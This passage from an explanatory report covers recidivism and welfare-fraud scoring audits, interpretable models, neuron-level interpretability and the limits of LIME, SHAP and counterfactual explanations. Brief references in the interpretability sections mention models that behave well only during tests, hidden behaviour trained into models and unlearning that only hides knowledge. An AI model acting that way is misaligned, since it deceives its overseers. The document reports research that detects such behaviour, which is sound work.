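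Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009 to inform decisions on parole and sentence conditions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 alternative point scores with similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019. The scores gave very different numbers of points to the same features, but two scores picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time.

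About 30% of the people still got conflicting predictions from the 78 models. The two figures are compatible because they count different things. If one model disagrees with the other 77 about somebody, that person counts fully towards the 30%, but fewer than 3% of the possible pairs of models disagree about them. If the models split 39 to 39, about half the pairs disagree. Singh and Castillo conclude that predictive multiplicity was limited in their case, and suggest that this is partly because they required every score to fall when a prisoner made progress and to have similar error rates across groups. That may well be so, but 30% is not far below the 44% for COMPAS, and the 78 models are only a sample of the possible ones, so adding more could raise the share but not lower it.

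Most of the conflicts in Catalonia concerned people close to the cut-off. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same pattern and also found that disagreement disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

Singh and Castillo would handle these cases by giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the good models produces, so that doubt favours the defendant. In their test, this cut the share of people wrongly marked as likely to return to prison from 43% with a single point score to 28%, but raised the share of actual returners missed from 17% to 31%. Each person's score still comes from one readable formula. Frohnapfel and colleagues would instead show the organisation using the system how much the models' predictions differ, and send the cases where they differ most to a human. They argue that this would help developers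 meet the EU AI Act's requirement to report accuracy for "specific persons".

Suppose 200 of 500 equally accurate models would have passed a job applicant, and the company happened to use one of the other 300. "Your recorded employment was too short" might be a faithful explanation of her rejection, but it would leave out that a different random seed could have got her an interview.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud score

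Journalists rarely get to examine a model that a government has used on real people, but they did in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by a fraud risk score between 0 and 1, using a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. In an average year, it selected around 1,000 of the highest-ranked people for investigation. Some only had to show documents, while others had investigators in their homes, reportedly going through the laundry and counting toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to cuts, large repayment demands or loss of the benefit.

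The model consisted of 500 boosted trees with up to nine checks each. The city trained it on people it had investigated before, labelled by whether they had broken the rules, deliberately or not. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship, how often they had emailed the city, and caseworkers' remarks on their appearance. One tree checks how old the person was when they had their first child, how long they have lived at their address, and how many appointments produced a certain kind of write-up. One path through this tree gives a score of 0.0066, and the other 499 trees also contribute to the person's final score.

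Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how its reporters obtained Rotterdam's welfare algorithm. They made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. The city handed over the trained model when faced with possible court action. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent a web page of charts instead. In the page's source code, the reporters found the records behind the charts, without names or postcodes. The city later said that this "should not have happened". Feathers, in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that the public waited six years after the system's introduction for a full picture of how it worked.

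The reporters ran two tests on every input. In the first, they compared groups as they appeared in the training data by counting how many people in each scored in the top tenth. In the second, they copied the data and changed only the input being tested. For gender, they set everyone to male in one copy and to female in the other, then scored both.

Parents appeared in the high-risk group almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest, but the figure was 1.09 when the reporters gave everybody one child and changed nothing else. Most of the difference therefore came from other fields that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. For gender, the pattern was reversed. Women's average scores were 0.01 higher than men's in the original data and almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed, so something else in women's records must have partly offset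 the penalty. The penalty also ranged from 0.018 for women with children to 0.022 for women without, which is a small interaction between gender and parenthood.

Language was the strongest proxy for ethnicity that Lighthouse Reports could identify, and about 20 inputs measured it in some way. People who hadn't passed the city's Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to be in the high-risk group as people who had. Changing only that field gave a ratio of just over 1.5, which rose to 2.22 when all the fields for Dutch proficiency were changed together.

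The career-break example shows why it matters to change inputs together. An auditor who changes only a will see half the effect if the score is a + b, and none if it is 2b. Testing inputs one at a time could therefore find no problem with any of them and miss the proxy. Combinations of traits had even larger effects. People were more than five times as likely to be in the high-risk group when every record was set to that of a migrant mother as when every record was set to that of a single Dutch man.

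Age affected the score most, nearly three times as much as the next input, and younger people got higher scores. Yet the people this harmed most were underrepresented in the training data, which included only 52 people under 27 when a representative sample would have had about 880.

The city's own evaluation found that the model was 50% better than choosing people at random. In a random sample, about 21% of people had broken a rule. If the improvement applies to that rate, roughly 32% of the people the model picked would have broken one, and two in three investigations would have found nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". That description is slightly harsh given the city's figure, but the accuracy curve she reviewed was only a little above the line for random selection.

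The investigation also had gaps. The reporters never received the fraud labels, so they couldn't check whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often. About half the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with 21% in the random sample, so the reporters' high-risk threshold differed from the city's. They reran the tests on synthetic data and got mostly similar results. They studied only the version from 2020 and 2021, although 70% of its inputs had also been in the version from 2017 and 2018.

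Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before suspending the system in 2021, and it conceded that such a model could never be entirely free of bias. It also agreed that the Dutch language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy. The city confirmed that nobody had used a script included in the code to check whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status.

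### Whether a readable model has to be less accurate

Rudin would not have allowed a model like Rotterdam's. She calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. She finds that boosted trees and neural networks often do no better than much simpler models on well-prepared structured data (tables with meaningful columns). The three-rule CORELS list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida records, although COMPAS requires more than 130 factors. Long forms are also prone to errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

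COMPAS is a slightly awkward example for Rudin's purpose because it is more secret than complicated. Rudin herself says its documentation suggests that people could read the formula if the company published it. Her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is a better example. The algorithms her team compared differed by at most 1% in performance. Because the team could read the models, they found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

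The Rashomon set gives a theoretical reason to expect this: if a great many models are almost equally accurate, there is a good chance at least one is simple. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) makes this argument against Breiman, who thought that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had told Breiman at the time that trees combined with additive models were "very accurate and interpretable", and experiments on newer credit data support his claim. The multiplicity that makes individual decisions arbitrary therefore also lets developers choose a model that people can understand.

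The Catalan study is a good test because an outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a boosted-tree program. Singh and Castillo compared both with a simple point score, using balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on people who return to prison and its accuracy on people who don't. CatBoost reached 70.7% and the point score 70.0%. The largest gap in false alarms between any two groups was 11.4 percentage points for CatBoost and 2.5 for the point score. RisCanvi reached only 55.3% and missed 84% of the people who returned to prison, even though it is also a readable model, a logistic regression. Switching from RisCanvi to a readable model with better training data gained almost 15 points, and switching from that to boosted trees added less than one.

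Other recent comparisons are less clear-cut. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* presents its results as further support for Rudin. It found no significant difference in accuracy among three compact models, but each had between 120 and 131 components, which few people would call readable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that adding terms to a linear model made it more accurate and less transparent, while one method for finding much smaller decision trees needed up to 100 times as much computing time. With that method, readability costs money instead of accuracy, and Rudin thinks the expense is worthwhile when the stakes are high.

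The strongest recent evidence against relying on simple models comes from lending. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3, a base model for tables, with CatBoost, and TabPFN-3 was better at ranking borrowers by their risk of default on 13 of 14 datasets. Both models are opaque, so the comparison doesn't directly test a readable score, and the margins may have been small. But CatBoost had been the strongest conventional method, and a simple model that could match it in 2025 may not match TabPFN-3. The case for simple models is weaker from the start for scanned pages and free text, because the columns have no natural meaning, and a readable scoring model would not have helped the applicant whose dates the extraction tool misread.

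A readable model can still be unfair. For its own welfare fraud model, Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Lighthouse Reports describes as a type of algorithm that prioritises explainability. The city found bias in testing and revised the model. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot, and the city scrapped the system. Rotterdam's model, by contrast, had been in use for four years.

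Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid opaque models when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. Her milder alternative would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable ones are. The second proposal seems the better place to start, because it would replace a general argument about trade-offs with a figure for the specific case. Rotterdam published no such figure, though an interpretable model would have needed only modest accuracy to outperform the one the city used.

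### Predicting an algorithm without reading it

People can sometimes predict what an algorithm will do even when its workings are too complex to follow. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,250 Americans saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. The participants weren't told how the algorithm worked. After some practice with feedback, they looked at pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

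The researchers expected people to predict an algorithm's results well only if it met three conditions. The concept behind it had to come to mind (available), hold together as a single idea (compact), and match the way people apply it themselves (aligned). Participants were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three and 54% of the time for the others. Computational complexity mattered much less. People could predict how GPT-4o, a large language model, ranked writing quality, but they did little better than chance when the algorithm just calculated commas as a share of punctuation, because hardly anyone thought of commas.

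This is partly encouraging for a job applicant. If a large model scored CVs by something close to what people mean by "relevant experience", she could guess fairly well how a change to hers would affect its score. But she could predict the score without knowing the reason for it. When the feed algorithm ranked posts only by likes, many participants believed that retweets, replies or views counted too. They still predicted well, because popular posts tend to have plenty of all four. Their theory would fail on a post with many replies and few likes, much as 2a and 2b differ once an applicant has a career break.

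## Why a model's weights are hard to read

Someone who understood the weights of a company's model would not have to guess whether it computes 2a or 2b. The developers of many large models publish the weights, but there are too many for a person to read. The largest version of Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, has 27 billion, and reading one per second without a break would take about 850 years. Size is only part of the difficulty, because even a network with three neurons can mislead someone who reads its weights.

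### One applicant's path through a small network

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, usually along with a fixed number, and passes on the total. In the simplest common design, it passes on zero instead if the total is negative. The number it passes on is called its activation. Suppose the scoring company replaces its formula with three neurons, N1 to N3. As before, a is the number of years an applicant has spent in work, and b is the number of years since the applicant left education.

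score = 2 × N1 − N2 + N3

| Neuron | What it computes | Activation when a = 4 and b = 7 | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | max(0, a) | 4 | +8 |
| N2 | max(0, b − a) | 3 | −3 |
| N3 | max(0, b − a − 2) | 1 | +1 |

The applicant, who has worked for four years and had a three-year break, gets 6 points. With the same four years of work and no break, the score would be 8. Together, N2 and N3 deduct one point for each year of a break, up to two points, but neither neuron contains that rule on its own. Someone who looked only at N3, which activates after breaks of more than two years and adds to the score, would conclude that the company rewards long breaks.

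The size of a weight isn't a reliable guide to its importance either. If an engineer multiplies the weights going into N2 by ten and divides the weight coming out of it by ten, every applicant still gets the same score.

A large language model works on the same principle but has more parts. For each token of text, it keeps a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Some of the additions come from attention, which moves information between tokens, and others come from blocks of neurons called MLPs. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million of these neurons.

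In the small network, one concept (the career break) is spread over two neurons. A single neuron can also respond to several concepts. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls such a neuron polysemantic and attributes this behavior to a shortage of neurons. It defines an internal feature as any interpretable property that the network encodes, formally a direction in the space of activations. A direction can involve many neurons, so a network can have more internal features than neurons.

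### Three concepts in two numbers

Storing more concepts than there are numbers to hold them is called superposition, and the smallest case fits on a sheet of paper. Suppose a network has to pass on whether a CV mentions nursing, the army or farming, but has only two numbers to do it with. It can give each concept an arrow from the centre of the page, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart:

- nursing = (1, 0)
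- army = (−0.5, 0.87)
- farming = (−0.5, −0.87)

If a CV mentions two of these concepts, the network adds their arrows. To read a concept back, a later layer multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that concept's arrow, adds the two products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

| The CV mentions | Stored numbers | Reading for nursing | Reading for army | Reading for farming |
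|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Army | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Farming | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nursing and army | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network stores the concepts perfectly as long as a CV mentions only one of the three. If two appear together, each comes out at half strength, and if all three do, they cancel to nothing. If each concept appears in 1% of CVs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about three CVs out of 10,000, so the network loses very little.

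Storing three concepts in two numbers causes more trouble for the person inspecting the network. The first number changes with all three concepts, and detecting the army concept requires both numbers. An engineer could also rotate the three arrows by 10 degrees, adjust the later layer to match, and get the same readings from different stored numbers. A network with thousands of numbers instead of two has room for far more nearly perpendicular arrows than numbers, and nobody has a list of which concepts the arrows stand for.

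### How researchers take a network apart

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to translate a network's computations into steps that people can follow. Researchers commonly start by looking for the arrows with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It turns a list of activations x into a longer list z, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = max(0, Ex + c)

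x̂ = Dz

E and D are tables of weights, c is a list of fixed numbers, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises activity in z, so that only a few entries are above zero for any one input, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. In the CV example, x has two numbers and z has three, and a well-trained autoencoder would turn (−0.5, 0.87) into something close to (0, 1, 0). Researchers then read the texts that activate each entry most strongly and give it a name, such as "army".

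They also choose how many entries z has. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) described this number as a "knob" for the resolution of the picture, since a larger set of internal features gives a finer view.

The next step is to trace a circuit, the part of the network that carries out a particular task. Researchers run one input through the network, estimate (usually from gradients) how much each internal feature contributed to the output, and keep the largest contributors and the connections between them. In the three-neuron network, the circuit for career breaks is N2, N3 and their links to the score.

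So far the researchers have only observed the network, and a component may be active without affecting anything. They therefore test N3 by switching it off. If it limits the penalty for long breaks, the applicant's score should fall from 6 to 5, and the score of anyone with a one-year break should not change. Both predictions are correct.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a language model's neurons directly, without an autoencoder. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is open and sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons, or "experts". Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, a second model predicted with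 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage.

Tigges and colleagues also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair. Using the descriptions, a model wrote passages that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The 73% is more impressive than the 95%, which comes from comparisons with random text. It is fairly easy to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one, but it would be harder to tell it from a passage about Utah. Both figures describe individual neurons, and neither measures how well anyone could explain a complete answer.

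### What the autoencoder misses

An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly, and researchers can measure how much this harms the model's predictions by putting x̂ back into the network in place of x. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated that this substitution at a single layer typically made a language model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which may do further damage. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that converting a rise in prediction error into computing power is tricky, and newer autoencoders may do better. Bushnaq's underlying point, which doesn't depend on the exact fraction, is that an autoencoder could miss half or even nine-tenths of the internal features while the model's prediction error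 rose only slightly.

Some of the internal features a sparse autoencoder finds may be partly products of the autoencoder itself. In the CV example, an autoencoder with four entries could use the fourth for army nurses. With suitable fixed numbers, it would rebuild every CV that mentions nursing, the army or both without error, even though the network only added the arrows for nursing and the army and never stored army nurses as a separate concept. Barez and colleagues list this kind of splitting among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicated internal features, entries that never activate, and sets of internal features that change when the autoencoder is retrained with a different random seed. If one audit attributes a rejection to "nurse" and another attributes it to "army nurse", the difference may come from the seed.

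### Explanations of a network that had learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early Google language model, after replacing all its trained weights with random numbers.

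The researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews into this scrambled network and looked for patterns of activation that correlated with whether a review was positive. They found some that passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This was expected, because about one in twenty correlations between unrelated quantities passes that threshold by chance, and the researchers deliberately did not correct for running many tests. A simple classifier, or probe, trained on the activations could also predict the sentiment to some extent, probably because random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, leaving detectable traces of words like "awful" and "superb". The probe's success shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not that the network uses it.

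*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also reviews work that found the same weakness in more elaborate methods. Sparse autoencoders produced apparently interpretable internal features from random networks, and searches for circuits produced explanations of such networks. The obvious safeguard is to also run each method on a randomised copy of the network and report how much better it does on the real one. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects considerably smaller. The paper treats the comparison as a minimum requirement, because a method can pass and still give one of several incompatible explanations.

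Suppose a model passes an applicant if either of two neurons, P and Q, is active, and her CV activates both. Switching off either neuron alone doesn't change the result, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. A second researcher, looking for the smallest circuit that still passes her, may find only P, and a third may find only Q. All three intervened on the model properly and reported their results accurately. Large networks contain many backup routes like this, and exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour.

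Switching off P and Q together would reveal the arrangement, much as changing all the Dutch language fields together revealed their full effect in Rotterdam. But 20 neurons can be combined in more than a million ways, so researchers can't test every combination and need some idea of which ones to try.

In their November 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues doubt whether current methods are enough. They want mechanistic interpretability to catch failures that behavioural tests miss, such as a model that behaves well only during tests, but they find it unclear whether the methods are suited to this. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

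### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Some of the best evidence against this pessimism comes from Nick Cammarata, who used to share it. In 2020 he helped present the InceptionV1 findings as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread those findings. He now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

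The people who first studied InceptionV1 could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames much of this confusion on the network's old design. He retrained the network with design improvements that are now standard, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Estimates of how many neurons are interpretable in language models have risen just as much. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small model for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He classified about 90% of poles as having one main job and about 7% as having two related jobs,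 and did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

In his view, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started by detecting one of them and gradually came to detect the others. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find the combination arbitrary.

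The percentage of neurons with "one job" depends on what counts as a job. Another of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that activates for the Titanic and, more weakly, for other voyages and steam engines. He accepts that the percentage changes with how such neurons are counted, and offers it only as a rough guide.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) avoid some of this vagueness by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and on questions about the Bible. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though it would look like a textbook polysemantic neuron if judged only by what makes it fire.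 In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

These results make autoencoders less necessary than they seemed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) had already found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as autoencoders do. The results don't rule out superposition outside the neurons. Linsefors (*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026) thinks superposition is too noisy to work well in the neurons but expects something like it in the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes between layers, where the need for compression is much greater. If so, the arrows in the CV example would describe the residual stream, and the neurons that read and write it would be fairly free of superposition.

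Several prominent researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that nobody understands more than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Potts's October objection weakened in November, when Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. Hilton's is harder to answer, because describing every neuron would not explain how they work together, and Cammarata himself leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter.

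A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether Goodfire's main sparsity result holds beyond one model. They tested 23 open models and asked how many neurons each one needs per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
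|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's own figure also looks less striking if we count the "shared expert", a block of neurons that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues switched off all but 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts but left the shared expert untouched. With it included, about 18% of the active neurons stayed on. None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main function, which inneratom-ai have yet to test.

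### From readable neurons to a whole decision

Suppose Cammarata is right and every neuron comes with an accurate label. At one minute per neuron, a person would still need almost 600 eight-hour days to read the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 needs for one token, and a short letter to a job applicant has a few hundred tokens. AI agents can do most of that reading, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, but then somebody has to check the agents' work. A narrow question needs a much smaller circuit, but Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though the neurons involved were mostly related to that fact.

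The part of a model that is easiest to put into words may be the smaller part. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found a set of internal representations that a model can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. All the neuron studies also used open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks it reasonable to expect at least some of the findings to transfer to the leading companies' closed models, but nobody outside those companies can check.

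Readable neurons are already useful for narrower jobs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the base models, and the differences helped auditors find hidden behaviour that someone had trained into the models. Most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. But the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples.

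The company whose extraction tool misread the applicant's two-column CV could use the same methods. It might find the neurons that match dates to jobs, predict which layouts will make them fail, and confirm the prediction by changing their activations. This would explain how the tool made the mistake, but not whether the training data had too few two-column pages, which is a question for training-data attribution, or why the employer set the cut-off at 0.60. To find out whether the layout caused the error in her case, the company could retype her CV in one column and run it again, without examining any neurons.

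## How far explanations produced after a decision can be trusted

Most post hoc explanations summarise many small experiments on a model's input, like retyping a CV and running it again. A program changes facts about an applicant, records how the score changes, and reports the pattern. It doesn't need the model's weights, so a company can use the program on a model it only rents. But the report is much simpler than the model, and what it leaves out depends on settings the applicant never sees.

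### A straight line around one record

One popular method, LIME, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It makes many altered copies of a person's record, runs the model on each, and fits a straight-line score to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. If x is the record, z a copy, f the model and g the straight-line score, LIME looks for the g that minimises

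sum over all copies of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for using many features

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ determines how quickly a copy's weight shrinks with distance.

Take the three-neuron network and the applicant with four years in work and seven since leaving education. She scored 6, after losing the maximum of 2 points for her career break. Here are eight altered copies of her record, with their weights for two values of σ:

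| Change to her record | Score | Weight if σ = 1 | Weight if σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more year in work | 8 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| One year less in work | 4 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| Three more years in work | 14 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
| Three years less in work | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
| One more year since education | 6 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| One year less since education | 6 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| Three more years since education | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
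| Three years less since education | 8 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |

With σ = 1, the best line adds 2.00 points for each year in work and nothing for each year since education. With σ = 3, it adds 2.26 points for each year in work and deducts 0.26 for each year since education. Both lines are calculated correctly. Small changes to this applicant's record leave her with a break of at least two years, where the deduction no longer changes, so the σ = 1 line misses the deduction. She would conclude from that line that the years since she left education made no difference to her score.

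Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model bends sharply even close to the record, there may be no straight line that represents it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the copies and showing the user the result. This check would not help here, because the first line fits the nearby copies almost perfectly. LIME also draws its copies at random, usually thousands of them, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanations.

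### Dividing the credit among features

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from a comparison score and divides the difference between that and the applicant's score among her features. The method comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a shared cost among the people who ran it up. The credit for feature i is

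φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is a set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in it, n is the total number of features, and v(S) is the score when the model has the applicant's values only for the features in S. This means replacing the comparison values with the applicant's, one feature at a time, recording how much each replacement changes the score, and averaging each feature's changes over every possible order.

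Suppose the comparison is a past hire with five years in work and five since education, who scores 10. Switching years in work first lowers the score from 10 to 7, and then switching years since education lowers it to 6. In the other order, the score goes from 10 to 8 to 6. Years in work therefore gets the average of −3 and −2, which is −2.5, and years since education gets −1.5. These add up to the 4-point difference between the two people.

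Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division of the credit has a certain set of attractive properties, such as adding up exactly to the model's output. But the proof takes the function v as given, and the result changes a great deal with the choice of comparison:

| Comparison person | Comparison score | Credit for years in work | Credit for years since education |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years in work, 5 since education | 10 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
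| 4 years in work, 4 since education | 8 | 0 | −2 |
| 7 years in work, 7 since education | 14 | −8 | 0 |

The applicant and the network are the same in every row. If she is compared with somebody who has worked as long as she has, all her lost points come from the time since she left education. But they all come from having worked for too short a time if the comparison is with somebody who left education when she did.

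SHAP programs usually average over many comparison people from the training data, so they need a rule for filling in the features treated as unknown. One rule draws the unknown values at random, regardless of the known ones. This can create impossible people, such as someone with ten years of work in the seven years since school. Another rule draws only from people who share the applicant's known values. This keeps the combinations realistic, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that it spreads credit to correlated features that the model may not use. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists a third rule, which follows the causal relations between features and therefore only works if someone knows them.

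Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an example of the second rule going wrong. A model's output is y², and it ignores another feature, x. Nearly everyone in the data has x = 1 and y = 1 or 2, but one person has 5 for both. That person's output is 25, and the average is about 2.5. Knowing that x is 5 is enough to identify the person, so x gets half the credit for the 22.5-point difference. They also trained a diabetes model on data from 442 patients. It used only three of ten features, but the other seven also received credit. An auditor checking for discrimination could therefore wrongly conclude that a model uses gender or ethnicity. Sundararajan and Najmi think that having so many versions of the Shapley value makes the uniqueness proof meaningless. This seems right as a criticism of how people cite the proof, though the version with a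 single comparison person gives unused features no credit.

### "You would have been accepted if..."

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For a rejected applicant, a program searches for the most similar record that the model would accept. Anyone who can run the model can check the result by entering the changed record. Explanations that assign each input a share of the credit for a decision can't be checked this way.

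Several such records usually exist. The applicant with the misread CV needed another 0.25 to reach the cut-off. Each year of employment adds 0.05 and each qualification 0.10, so the employer could truthfully give her any of these explanations:

- She would have been accepted with six years of employment instead of one.
- She would have been accepted with four relevant qualifications instead of one.
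- She would have been accepted with two years of employment and three qualifications.

The first explanation, about years of employment, would probably make her object that she has seven, which would expose the mistake. The second, about qualifications, might lead her to take evening classes. Which one she gets depends on how the program measures distance. If it counts a year and a qualification as equally large steps, five extra years are further away than three extra qualifications, and she may never hear about the years.

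Some counterfactuals are also useless as advice. The applicant with the career break would have reached 8 points if she had left education three years later, but she can't change that now. A developer can set the program to hold such features fixed, but a reason nobody can act on may still be the one that matters in a discrimination claim.

### Rival methods and repeated runs

When two methods give different reasons for the same decision, users have no agreed way to choose between them. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, cites earlier work that found such disagreements to be common and that practitioners settle them with improvised rules of thumb. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that, on a standard set of German credit records, three versions of SHAP agreed on the ten most important features, but LIME's top ten included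 only six of them.

SHAP can also give different explanations for the same decision. For a model with 315 features, like Rotterdam's, calculating each feature's credit exactly would mean checking a 95-digit number of combinations, so programs use a sample instead. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran it repeatedly on the same people, using four datasets and five kinds of model. In one example, a model refuses someone a loan with high confidence. In the first run, the three main reasons are the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the second, they are savings, the state of the checking account and credit history, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

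Hwang and colleagues found that runs disagreed substantially across their datasets, even for confident predictions and sometimes about which feature mattered most. Replacing the comparison people with a few typical profiles made the runs more consistent. But it also moved some explanations far from those based on the full training data, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the explanations are right.

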